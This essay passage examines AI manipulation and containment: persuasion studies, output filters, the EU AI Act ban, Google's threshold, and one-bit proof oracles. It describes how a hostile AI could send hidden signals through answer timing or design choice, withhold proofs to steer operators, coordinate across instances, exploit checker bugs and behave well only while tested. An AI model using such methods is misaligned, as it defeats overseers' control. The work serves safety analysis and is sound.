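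Suppose a doctor recommends an operation. She tells her patient that 90 of every 100 people who have it are alive five years later, which is true. She doesn't mention that 88 of every 100 are alive after five years on tablets alone. The patient agrees to the operation because he thinks it will probably save his life.

Joseph Raz connects manipulation with bypassing a person's capacity for rational deliberation. The patient reasoned sensibly from the figure he had, so on this account the doctor probably didn't manipulate him. This isn't certain because, as Kenton and colleagues note, it is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation. The account may also be too broad, since graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body arguably bypass rational decision-making but aren't obviously manipulative.

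Robert Noggle has treated manipulation as a kind of trickery that leaves someone with faulty beliefs, desires or emotions. On his account, the doctor manipulated the patient, because the patient now wrongly believes that the operation makes a large difference. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty state is typically not in the person's interests. On her version, whether the doctor manipulated the patient may depend on whether two extra survivors in every hundred are worth the pain and the recovery, and patients will disagree about that.

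A third account equates manipulation with pressure, meaning that the speaker attaches a penalty to not complying. On this account, the doctor didn't manipulate him, because she attached no penalty. She would have if she had threatened to stop treating him.

Kenton and colleagues accept any of these three causes, but only if the person's response also benefits the speaker. A doctor who earns a fee for each operation would meet this condition, while one on a fixed salary might not, even if her words and their effect were the same. For an AI system, benefit could mean a higher reward under its training objective. The condition separates manipulation from error, and it lets people call a system manipulative without showing that it intends anything. Their separate definition of deception includes withholding information, so it would also cover the doctor with the fee, who profits when the patient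 responds as if the operation made a large difference, though it doesn't.

This definition is only partly usable as a specification. Developers know the training objective, so they can often check whether a response benefits the system. But if a chatbot earns reward whenever patients follow its advice, it benefits equally from good and bad advice, so the verifier has to rely on the part of the definition about the reader's mind. If the patient had already read about the tablets in a leaflet, the doctor's sentence would leave him with no false belief, and the trickery account would no longer count it as manipulation. A verifier with only the text could not distinguish this case from the original one.

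Kenton and colleagues made their definition broad because they would rather know about every such behaviour, even when it benefits the person. They admit that it may include jokes, emotional stories and plot twists. That breadth is useful if people review the cases the definition picks out, but a gatekeeper that enforced it strictly would block a lot of harmless conversation.

A rule against leaving things out would not be enough either. The doctor could comply by handing over sixty pages of accurate statistics, with the figure for tablets on page 41.

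### Checking the text before anyone reads it

A more practical suggestion is to put a filter between the chatbot and the reader, like the gatekeeper engineers could put in front of the grid's equipment. That gatekeeper works because the safe settings form a range of numbers. A text filter can screen for threats, insults or instructions for making weapons, but the doctor's sentence contains none of these. To catch it, the filter would have to identify the missing fact and predict what the patient will infer without it.

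Harm can also build up over many messages. In one month, a chatbot might give a worried parent thirty accurate reports of vaccine side effects and no information about the diseases the vaccines prevent. Each message would pass a check for accuracy. To detect the harm, the filter would need all of the month's messages and a record of what else the parent had read.

A person who checks an AI system's messages also reads them, and so can be influenced by them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the person who evaluates the system's behaviour could be someone other than the person talking to it. This should help when a message exploits the user's loneliness or debts, since the evaluator doesn't share them. It helps less against a misleading argument that would convince almost anyone. Developers can use another AI system as the filter instead, but then they need evidence that its judgements are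 right, and good results on past conversations don't prove this. Ball and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient filter can reliably separate harmful outputs from harmless ones in some settings.

Even a filter that interpreted text perfectly might not be able to identify who was going to use it. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked as someone who feared such treatment and wanted to prepare for it, Claude listed tactics, such as correcting the person in public over small things, with examples of how they might sound. A bully could ask in the same way and get the same list, and a filter that had only the conversation would have to treat both people alike.

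### Readers with limited resources

The same difficulty lies behind the theorem by Mattsson and colleagues that public advice can't always show the defender her best strategy without also helping the attacker find his. Finding either player's best strategy may take a long chain of steps that neither player can manage. But once the defender's best strategy is known, the attacker's follows from a system of linear equations, which is easier to solve because computers can work on many parts of it at the same time. An oracle that publicly gives the defender her best strategy therefore also gives the attacker what he needs to calculate his.

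The oracle could avoid this by advising only the defender, if it could identify her. Mattsson and colleagues discuss screening users in advance, or having the AI ask follow-up questions that a genuine victim could answer more easily than a bully. They add that an attacker could invent the answers, or behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later.

They also study readers who lack information rather than computing power, and find that leaving something out can help the defender. One of their games has four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects the result in two of them, and only the attacker's choice does in the other two. The player whose choice matters can secure a win if they know the situation, and otherwise has an even chance. Without advice, the defender wins half the time. She also wins half the time if the oracle always announces the situation,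 because each player then wins the two situations that depend on their own choice. But if the oracle announces the situation only when her choice matters, she wins in both of those situations and half the time in the others, or three-quarters of the time overall. A specification that banned every omission would forbid the policy that helps her most.

An oracle can also do harm by staying silent. In another game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the oracle can prove to the attacker which she is. Without the oracle, the attacker doesn't know, so he makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the oracle, a strong defender gets 3, because the oracle proves her strength and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2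 to −3.5, even though the oracle's only aim is to help her.

A filter can have a similar effect. If it blocks a chatbot's answers about a drug only when the side effects are serious, a patient who notices that an answer was blocked can guess that the side effects are serious. The designer could avoid this by blocking all answers about drugs, but then patients with harmless prescriptions would get no help.

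In the games about information, both players trust the AI and draw the right conclusions from what it reveals or withholds, so these games show that true advice can do harm even when its readers reason well. They don't prove that a safe chatbot is impossible, and none of the results concerns flattery or false arguments. Mattsson and colleagues also mention that an oracle that shares the defender's goals but knows more than she does might have reason to mislead both players, if this would help the defender in the long run. The value alignment that Dalrymple requires for a general chatbot would therefore have to cover how people want to be influenced, as well as what they want to happen.

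## Experiments on how AI text changes people, and rules that rely on such evidence

Nobody has a sound model of human psychology, but researchers can show an AI system's messages to thousands of people and measure what changes. They randomly assign people either to read the messages or to do something else, so a large difference between the two groups probably comes from the messages. This gives an estimate of the average effect, with a margin of error. Regulators and AI companies have to rely on such evidence because they have no proof.

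### A contest between AI and expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 295 human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Cash bonuses of £1,000 gave them a reason to try hard.

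The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten positions on British policy. Each participant answered three questions about one position, which gave a score from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and answered the same questions again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by providing information.

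In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still moved attitudes 4.1 points less than the AI. The third experiment used 19 canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5).

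In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group (interval 1.5 to 11.6). Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), more than three times as much. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

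In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

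| What Hackenburg and colleagues measured | AI's advantage over humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, against canvassers | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Attitudes 5 to 10 months later, against all human persuaders | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| Donations, against canvassers | 14.7 pence | 11.3 to 18.1 |
| New donations about 4.5 months later, against canvassers | 1.4 pence | −2.2 to 5.0 |

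These experiments are much better evidence than Yudkowsky's role-plays, but they tested strangers typing to paid volunteers. Canvassers usually talk to people, and the software stopped everyone from pasting prepared text, which may have slowed the human persuaders. A friend or a family doctor might also do better than a stranger. The donation was real but small, and giving 21 pence more to a children's charity isn't a harm. The experiments show that AI text can change what people think and do, which a safety argument must account for, but they don't measure how often it harms anyone.

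An average also doesn't show how the effect varies from person to person. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14 points, or that one person in seven moved by 98 and the rest didn't move at all. These cases may be equally good for advertising, but they are very different for safety, because in the second the system can almost reverse the opinions of a minority.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

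The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some AI persuaders to messages of roughly the same length and speed as the debaters'. The restriction cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters. It also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

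The restriction changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. It shows that a developer can reduce a chatbot's average influence, without knowing anything about the reader, by making the chatbot write less and more slowly. But most of the effect remained, and a restricted AI that persuades as well as a trained debater can still do harm.

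Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were almost equally likely to suspect the chatbot of lying whether few or many of its claims were false. An accuracy check would therefore detect false claims that readers can't detect alone. But it might not make the chatbot much less persuasive, since true claims also persuade.

In an earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied the AI systems themselves. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, could raise its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and changing the instructions in the prompt could raise it by as much as 27 per cent. These are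 relative increases, so a 51 per cent gain would turn an effect of 10 points into one of 15.1. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Where post-training and prompting made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. A developer who rewarded a model only for changing minds could therefore unintentionally make it less truthful. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also make a model more persuasive than the version that passed testing.

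### Flattery and manipulative wording

The persuaders in these experiments were instructed to change someone's mind, but a chatbot can also distort a person's judgement by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or tell them what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict with someone else became less willing to take steps to repair it. They also trusted the sycophantic model more than a less flattering one, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

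Suppose a woman misses her brother's wedding after an argument, and a chatbot tells her she was right to put herself first. She may be pleased and never apologise. That also hurts her brother, who hasn't read anything the chatbot wrote. A company that judged the chatbot by its users' ratings would count this conversation as a success.

The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This might explain the result, but the analysis was exploratory. The main outcome was what people said they were willing to do, not what they later did.

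*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of manipulative passages in a chatbot's text predicts the effect on readers. A reliable count might let developers avoid experiments on people. The researchers, mainly from Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

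The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as moving the participant towards one option. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with similarly one-sided information instead of talking to the model. Everyone then stated their opinion and faced two further choices, one involving money.

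The model used manipulative techniques when instructed to, and it could change people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used those techniques didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded, so the distinction between outputs and outcomes matters in practice as well as in proofs. Results also differed by topic and country, so a chatbot that has little effect on financial decisions in Britain might have more in India, or on questions about health.

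### Why trials don't give a worst-case bound

Suppose 3,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them comes to harm. If each person's chance of harm is p, and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, the chance that all 3,000 escape is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent. Any higher rate of harm would make such a clean result even less likely. Solving

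(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. In general, a trial of n people with no harm gives an upper bound of about 3/n.

If the chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 0.1 per cent of them is 1.2 million people. The true number of people harmed could be zero, but the trial can't exclude 1.2 million at the usual level of confidence. To bring the bound down to 1,000 people, the researchers would need about 3.6 million participants, with none of them harmed.

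Harms that also happen without the chatbot are harder to detect, because researchers have to look for an increase over the usual rate. In the earlier example, the limit was one extra hospital admission for psychosis per 100,000 users. If 30 in every 100,000 people were admitted each year anyway, a trial would need about 16 million users and as many controls to bring the 95 per cent upper bound on the increase down to one in 100,000, even if both groups had exactly the same rate in the trial.

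These calculations assume that the participants resemble the people who will use the chatbot. People in a mental health crisis may be unlikely to join an online study, but they can open a chatbot at any hour. If the harm happens mainly to them, the measured rate may be near zero however many people take part. An hour-long trial also can't detect dependence that takes a year to develop.

Even with a perfect sample of people, a trial tests only the messages that the chatbot happened to write. Suppose one conversation in ten million contains a message that talks the reader into giving away their savings. A trial of 3,000 conversations has roughly a 1 in 3,300 chance of including one. As long as the chatbot keeps producing such messages at the same low rate, the trial's conclusion is still correct, though a billion conversations would contain about a hundred of them. But the trial no longer applies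 if an update, a new prompt or a hidden aim leads the chatbot to send such a message whenever it would work.

A worst-case bound would have to cover that message and every other one the system could write. If 100 of the words in a 294-word reply could each be written in two ways, the reply would have about 10³⁰ versions. A trial could test only a tiny fraction of them, and researchers know of no equations that would let them infer how people would react to the rest.

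Testers could look for the worst messages instead of sampling at random, but showing that a message is harmless means showing it to someone it might harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they use small changes in belief and behaviour as a sign of larger risks. They also point out that tests on simulated readers, who can't be hurt, are limited by how realistic the simulation is. The tester would again need an accurate model of the reader, which the trial was supposed to replace.

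Trials are still good at detecting common effects and comparing two versions of a system. If a chatbot harms one user in a hundred, a trial of 3,000 people will almost certainly reveal it, provided that the harm appears during the trial and the researchers measure it. But trials are bad at ruling out rare effects, especially when the system can choose when to cause them.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

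The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies when a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, the technique distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A plausible causal link must connect all three. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

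The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission understands each element. They aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Suppose an investment company's chatbot truthfully tells customers that a fund grew by 40 per cent last year. It leaves out that the fund lost 60 per cent the year before, so £100 invested two years ago is now worth £56. A retired man reads the message, puts his savings into the fund and loses most of them.

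An authority would first have to identify a technique. Subliminal techniques include images that flash too briefly for a viewer to notice, and an inspector can find these in the software before anyone has watched them. The fund message is harder to classify because everything in it is true. The European Commission draws on consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision. The message could therefore count as deceptive, and an authority could find the omission before anyone invested.

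The ban can apply even if the company did not intend any of this, because it can cover techniques that a system learned in training. For example, a chatbot might learn to leave out bad years because customers rated it more highly when it did. But a chatbot that occasionally invents facts by accident may fall outside the ban if the provider warns users, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

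The next element is distorted behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. A trial can provide evidence of this. The company could show the missing figure to half of its customers and compare how many in each group invest. If 20 in 100 invest with the figure and 30 in 100 without it, the omission leads to about ten extra investments per hundred customers.

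The law doesn't require such a trial. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react. The European Commission notes that the equivalent test in consumer law isn't statistical. Courts use their own judgement, with help from behavioural research. If a chatbot tailors its messages to each person, authorities may consider particular individuals instead. They can act before anyone's behaviour has changed if they have enough evidence that it is likely to change.

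Harm counts only if it is significant. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity, its duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability all matter, but the effect on each person must still be material. Losing one's savings in retirement would probably qualify, while a bruise would not. A chatbot that tricked a million people into wasting £2 each might fall outside the ban, although consumer law could apply. A small shift in a whole country's political opinions could be even harder to fit into this definition.

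Experiments can't fully establish the causal link for any one investor. The company's trial shows that about ten of the thirty investors wouldn't have invested if they had seen the missing figure, but not which ten. The retired man may be one of the twenty who would have invested anyway. The ban requires only a plausible link, so this uncertainty needn't defeat the case. An authority would also ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable precautions. The company could have foreseen the harm here, because it knew the fund's history.

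In principle, the ban can apply before anyone is hurt. This works best when the danger is visible in the design or the provider already knows about it. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that steers some users into exercising too much without rest or water. If the provider can expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban applies even if the provider never meant to hurt them.

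Other harms become visible only later, because psychological harm may build up slowly and a chatbot may behave well while people are testing it. The guidelines mention systems that learn to recognise an evaluation and stop their unwanted behaviour until it ends, which would also make any experiment unreliable. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen an effect, its first victims may not be able to rely on the ban. Their cases would mainly help later victims, by making the same harm foreseeable.

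The ban has little enforcement history. It took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable six months later. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

AI companies also set limits for themselves, some of which concern what a model can do, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects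 that it may change considerably.

Google assesses a new model before its first release outside the company. It sets an alert level below the threshold, so that it gets a warning before the model is dangerous enough to cross it. If a model reaches the threshold, Google has to add safeguards and prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google published some results from the trials by Akbulut and colleagues in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro.

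A check of this kind can stop a model that is extremely persuasive but hasn't yet persuaded anyone outside a laboratory. The European ban might not apply to that model, because the system isn't yet using manipulative techniques on anyone. Conversely, a chatbot that flatters lonely users until some of them harm themselves might violate the European ban without coming near Google's threshold, which concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others on a large scale.

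The threshold is also hard to apply to experimental results. Google doesn't specify in its definition how many points of attitude change count as "substantially". One assessor might think a shift of 13.9 points is clearly enough, while another might point out that most of it is gone within a year. Both would have to guess how results from small choices in a study carry over to an election or a financial panic. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

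Google's framework has additional, lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm in weapons and AI research, but not in manipulation. If Google finds that a model is below the single manipulation threshold, it treats the manipulation risk as acceptable for release. This is a decision about how much evidence is enough, and it doesn't establish that the model is harmless.

Google may still release a model above the threshold. When it judges the remaining risk, it can consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. This is reasonable for one company at a time, but if four companies have equally manipulative models, each can cite the other three to justify its own release, and all four models reach the public.

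After release, Google monitors how people use the model and can revise its safeguards when it learns of an incident. Monitoring may reveal rare effects that no trial was large enough to find, but only after they have happened. It is also better at detecting what the model writes than the effects of that writing. If the retired man had used a Google chatbot, the company could have a record of the message about the fund, but it might not learn that he had lost his savings unless somebody reported it.

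## A theorem checker that returns a single bit

If a system can send only two messages, people can think through both before they switch it on, whereas nobody can test every version of a 294-word reply. Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a system in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. An AI searches for a proof of a theorem that people have chosen, and a simple program checks what it finds. The people never see the proof, only a 1 if it is valid and a 0 otherwise.

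### From open answers to one bit

In the dialogue, Alice proposes restrictions and Bob looks for ways round them. Alice starts with an oracle, which can act only through the people who read its answers. Bob replies that this holds only if its builders can give it a stable goal of doing nothing except answering. An answer could also be the source code of a second AI that acts in the world.

Alice then moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for the answers. This closes the physical routes even if the AI turns hostile. Bob worries that currents in the transistors would give off radio waves, so Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. The AI would struggle to work out how its calculations affect anything outside. But Bob says it can still manipulate the person who receives the answers. Keeping it ignorant of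 humans may not help, because it could deduce a lot from its own code.

Next, Alice limits each answer to a few bits, which is too short for an argument or a promise. Bob points out that the AI could also send information by choosing when to answer. If an answer can arrive in any second of an hour, the AI can choose among 3,600 moments, which adds nearly 12 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time prevents this.

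Even one bit can be dangerous if the AI is free to choose it. If Alice asks which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI, the AI can name either, and people have no way to check the answer. A hostile AI could name the policy that would help some future AI take over.

Her final version accepts only proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. The proofs must start from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of assumptions from which mathematicians can derive most of their subject. A checker outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the checker, presumably so that nobody can recover the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

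### What a 1 and a 0 mean

The last step works because people decide what a 1 means before the AI starts. Suppose a hospital's engineers describe their infusion pump's software formally and ask for a proof that it never sets a rate above 5 millilitres per hour. The checker returns a 1 only for a valid proof, so the AI can't get a 1 if no proof exists. If one does exist, the AI can only submit a valid proof or fail to. Adding a persuasive explanation wouldn't help, because nobody would read it.

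The engineers can also decide beforehand to install the software after a 1 and keep the old version after a 0. They don't need a theory of their own psychology to do this, because they can look at both cases in advance. A 1 still doesn't guarantee that patients are safe. Their safety also depends on whether 5 millilitres is a safe limit and whether the real pump matches the description.

A 0 is much less informative. The theorem may be false, or true but impossible to prove from the axioms. A proof may exist that the AI couldn't find in the time allowed, or the AI may have found one and withheld it. The engineers could submit the opposite claim as a second theorem, and a 1 there would show that the software can exceed the limit. If both answers are 0, the engineers still don't know whether it can.

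A hostile AI can steer people by withholding proofs. Suppose the engineers try their simplest software first and try a more complicated version only if the checker returns 0. The AI could prove the theorems for both versions, but it withholds the first proof because the complicated version has a faulty alarm, which neither theorem covers. The checker then correctly returns 1 for the complicated version, and the engineers install the worse software.

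*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a 2022 post about getting safe answers from a dangerous system, calls such withholding a potentially fatal obstacle. (A pivotal act would take humanity out of danger from AI.) The post suggests deciding in advance which question will follow each answer. This helps only if people would accept every outcome the plan allows. The hospital's engineers did have a plan, and they would have had to inspect the alarm before they started. Each further question also gives the AI another choice.

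The design also depends on the checker. Like the checking program in Dalrymple's plan, it can be very simple, because it only has to confirm that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one reader objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a reliable checker. Others replied that the theorem concerns statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. It limits what anyone can prove, but doesn't prevent a checker from determining whether a given proof is valid.

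Ordinary bugs are a more serious problem. Another commenter estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line checker would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing an error, which a hostile AI might exploit to send more than a single bit. People would therefore want to prove the checker itself correct, which is realistic only because it is so small.

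### Encryption and rebuilt proofs

Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, also from 2010, had proposed stricter isolation than a chamber on the Moon. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its data stay encrypted. Without the secret key, nobody can tell an encrypted run of a hostile AI from that of a harmless program. Bob's radio waves would then carry nothing anyone could use, as long as the encryption isn't broken and the AI can't get the key. After the run, the operators decrypt one bit, which shows whether the AI's output passed a test.

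In Christiano's main example, more than one bit eventually comes out. The AI has to write a new AI that is provably friendly. If the new AI passes the test, the operators run it and decrypt its output. Christiano thought the weak point was the test for friendliness, not the encryption. However, *FHE can't save us*, a later reply, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) multiplies the computation needed by 1,000 to 1,000,000, so a three-hour run would take between four months and about 340 years on the same hardware.

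A single bit also can't give people the solution itself. If they ask whether a design for a molecular machine exists, a 1 doesn't tell them how to build the machine. They could let the filter print any valid answer, but Christiano warns that a valid proof might also contain a coded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence.

His alternative was to rebuild the answer from verdicts. Suppose the valid proofs of a theorem, written in binary, are 010, 101 and 110. The operators ask whether any proof begins with 0 and get a 1. They get a 0 for 00, so they try 01 and then 010. They end up with the first proof in numerical order rather than one the AI chose.

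This fails if the AI withholds proofs. If it wants people to read 110, it can pretend to have no proof that begins with 0 or 10. Christiano tried to prevent this by putting each question to a separate AI that cared more about its own reward than about anything that might happen later. Commenters objected that the AIs might coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. Christiano later added that the scheme doesn't work.

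*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes a partial fix in which the AI must prove its negative answers too. It uses interactive proofs, in which the checker asks random questions that the AI can't predict. Suppose a man claims he can taste the difference between two wines. A sceptic secretly pours one or the other twenty times. If the man is only guessing, he has about one chance in a million of naming all twenty correctly. Computer scientists have shown that exchanges of this general kind can settle any question that a computer could answer with limited memory, however long it took.

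With this method, the AI could no longer falsely claim that no proof begins with 0. Its only choice would be whether to let the operators find 010 or give them no answer. The post leaves open how much extra work the interactive proofs would require from the AI.

### The charge of uselessness

As soon as Bob accepts the one-bit system, he calls it useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world. He agrees that the system could advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but he wants something to protect people from other dangerous AIs. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on that problem, most of the effort went into thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Bob thinks the system would have advanced the institute's field by perhaps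 a week or a month.

Alice then asks whether the AI could also suggest theorems. Bob answers that this would again let the AI send the reader a lot of information. If the AI names ten theorems, in order, from a list of a million, it has about 10⁶⁰ possible messages. Even if it proved all ten, it would still have chosen what the researchers would think about next. If they were using the theorems to design an AI, a hidden flaw in the approach could end up in the design.

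A checker that returns a single bit can still be useful. Sarma and Hay note that people use theorem provers largely to check software and hardware in which mistakes would have serious consequences. For engineers who already have a program and want to know whether to trust it, a 1 is very useful, and they may not want to read the proof. The bit is less useful if the AI also writes the program, because the AI can then choose any program that satisfies the theorem.

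By Bob's standard, the question is still open. According to *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, rebuilt answers could supply proofs, software and hardware designs, but these probably wouldn't be enough for a pivotal act. Designs for molecular machines might be enough if people could specify mathematically what they wanted, but writing that question would be the hard part, as it is in the dialogue.

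### Machine-written proofs in 2026

The oracle in the dialogue was hypothetical, but AI systems now produce proofs in large numbers. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. Each came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the formal proofs had no unproven steps.

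On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

If OpenAI had put the same 4,000 problems through the one-bit checker and published only the ones and zeros, mathematicians would still have gained something. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis among the claimed results. If the checker confirmed that result, anyone who had proved a theorem by assuming it could drop the assumption without reading the proof.

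The verdicts would also have been more reliable than some of the manuscripts. About 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. A sound checker would have returned a 0 for the faulty proof. A mistake in an informal proof can survive if the argument convinces the reader. OpenAI said of an earlier set of proof attempts, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

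The checker's output doesn't show whether people have asked the right question, though, so somebody has to read the formal statement carefully. A mathematician might want to know whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If she writes "p or p + 2 is prime" where she meant "and", the AI can easily get a 1 while the famous problem remains unsolved.

On Lean's public leaderboard, people review each problem before it joins the list, and software checks the submitted solutions. The top system, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems. The board links to proofs only where they are public, so visitors see just the verdict for the rest. Most of the problems already have known solutions, so the verdicts mainly measure the provers' ability.

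### What people get from reading a proof

One reader of Christiano's 2010 post asked what people would gain from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that they couldn't get by assuming it. Another replied that proving something so hard usually requires new ideas that apply elsewhere. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made great progress on a broader conjecture, which others fully proved a few years later. Work on cubic equations led mathematicians to complex numbers. A machine that returned only a 1 for Fermat's theorem would have settled the question without teaching anyone Wiles's methods.

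Many mathematicians reacted to the 2026 results in the same spirit. AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without payment, says it is concerned about the future of "deep human understanding of mathematics". Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group recommends that companies publish formal proofs where possible and fund researchers' efforts to understand the results. The group also recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists can't use.

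The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) went further and denied that the October release advances the subject at all. That seems too harsh if the results are correct, since other mathematicians can build on them. But people dissatisfied with 722 manuscripts would hardly prefer 4,000 bits. Unlike the hospital's engineers, who get nearly all the value from the verdict, they get most of it from the proof.

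A designer also can't easily combine the safety of the verdict with the benefit of the proof. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an author who wants to teach picks the one that makes the main idea clear, decides which steps to dwell on and adds examples. An AI with a hidden aim could use the same choices to influence its readers. Rebuilding the shortest proof from verdicts removes those choices, but that proof would probably be very hard to learn from, because it would omit everything that isn't logically necessary. A person could write the explanation instead, just as people edited OpenAI's paper on the weaker Riemann Hypothesis to make it more readable, but they would first have to read what the AI wrote.

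## An engineering design with a limit on hidden choice

An engineer needs a design to build from, so a one-bit verdict that a suitable design exists is of little use to her. If several designs satisfy her specification, the AI system chooses which one she sees, and it could use that choice to send her a message. Eight acceptable designs can stand for eight different messages, whatever the designs are for. Dalrymple and Ammann have both proposed limits on how much information such a choice can carry. These limits would apply even if nobody ever found or understood the message.

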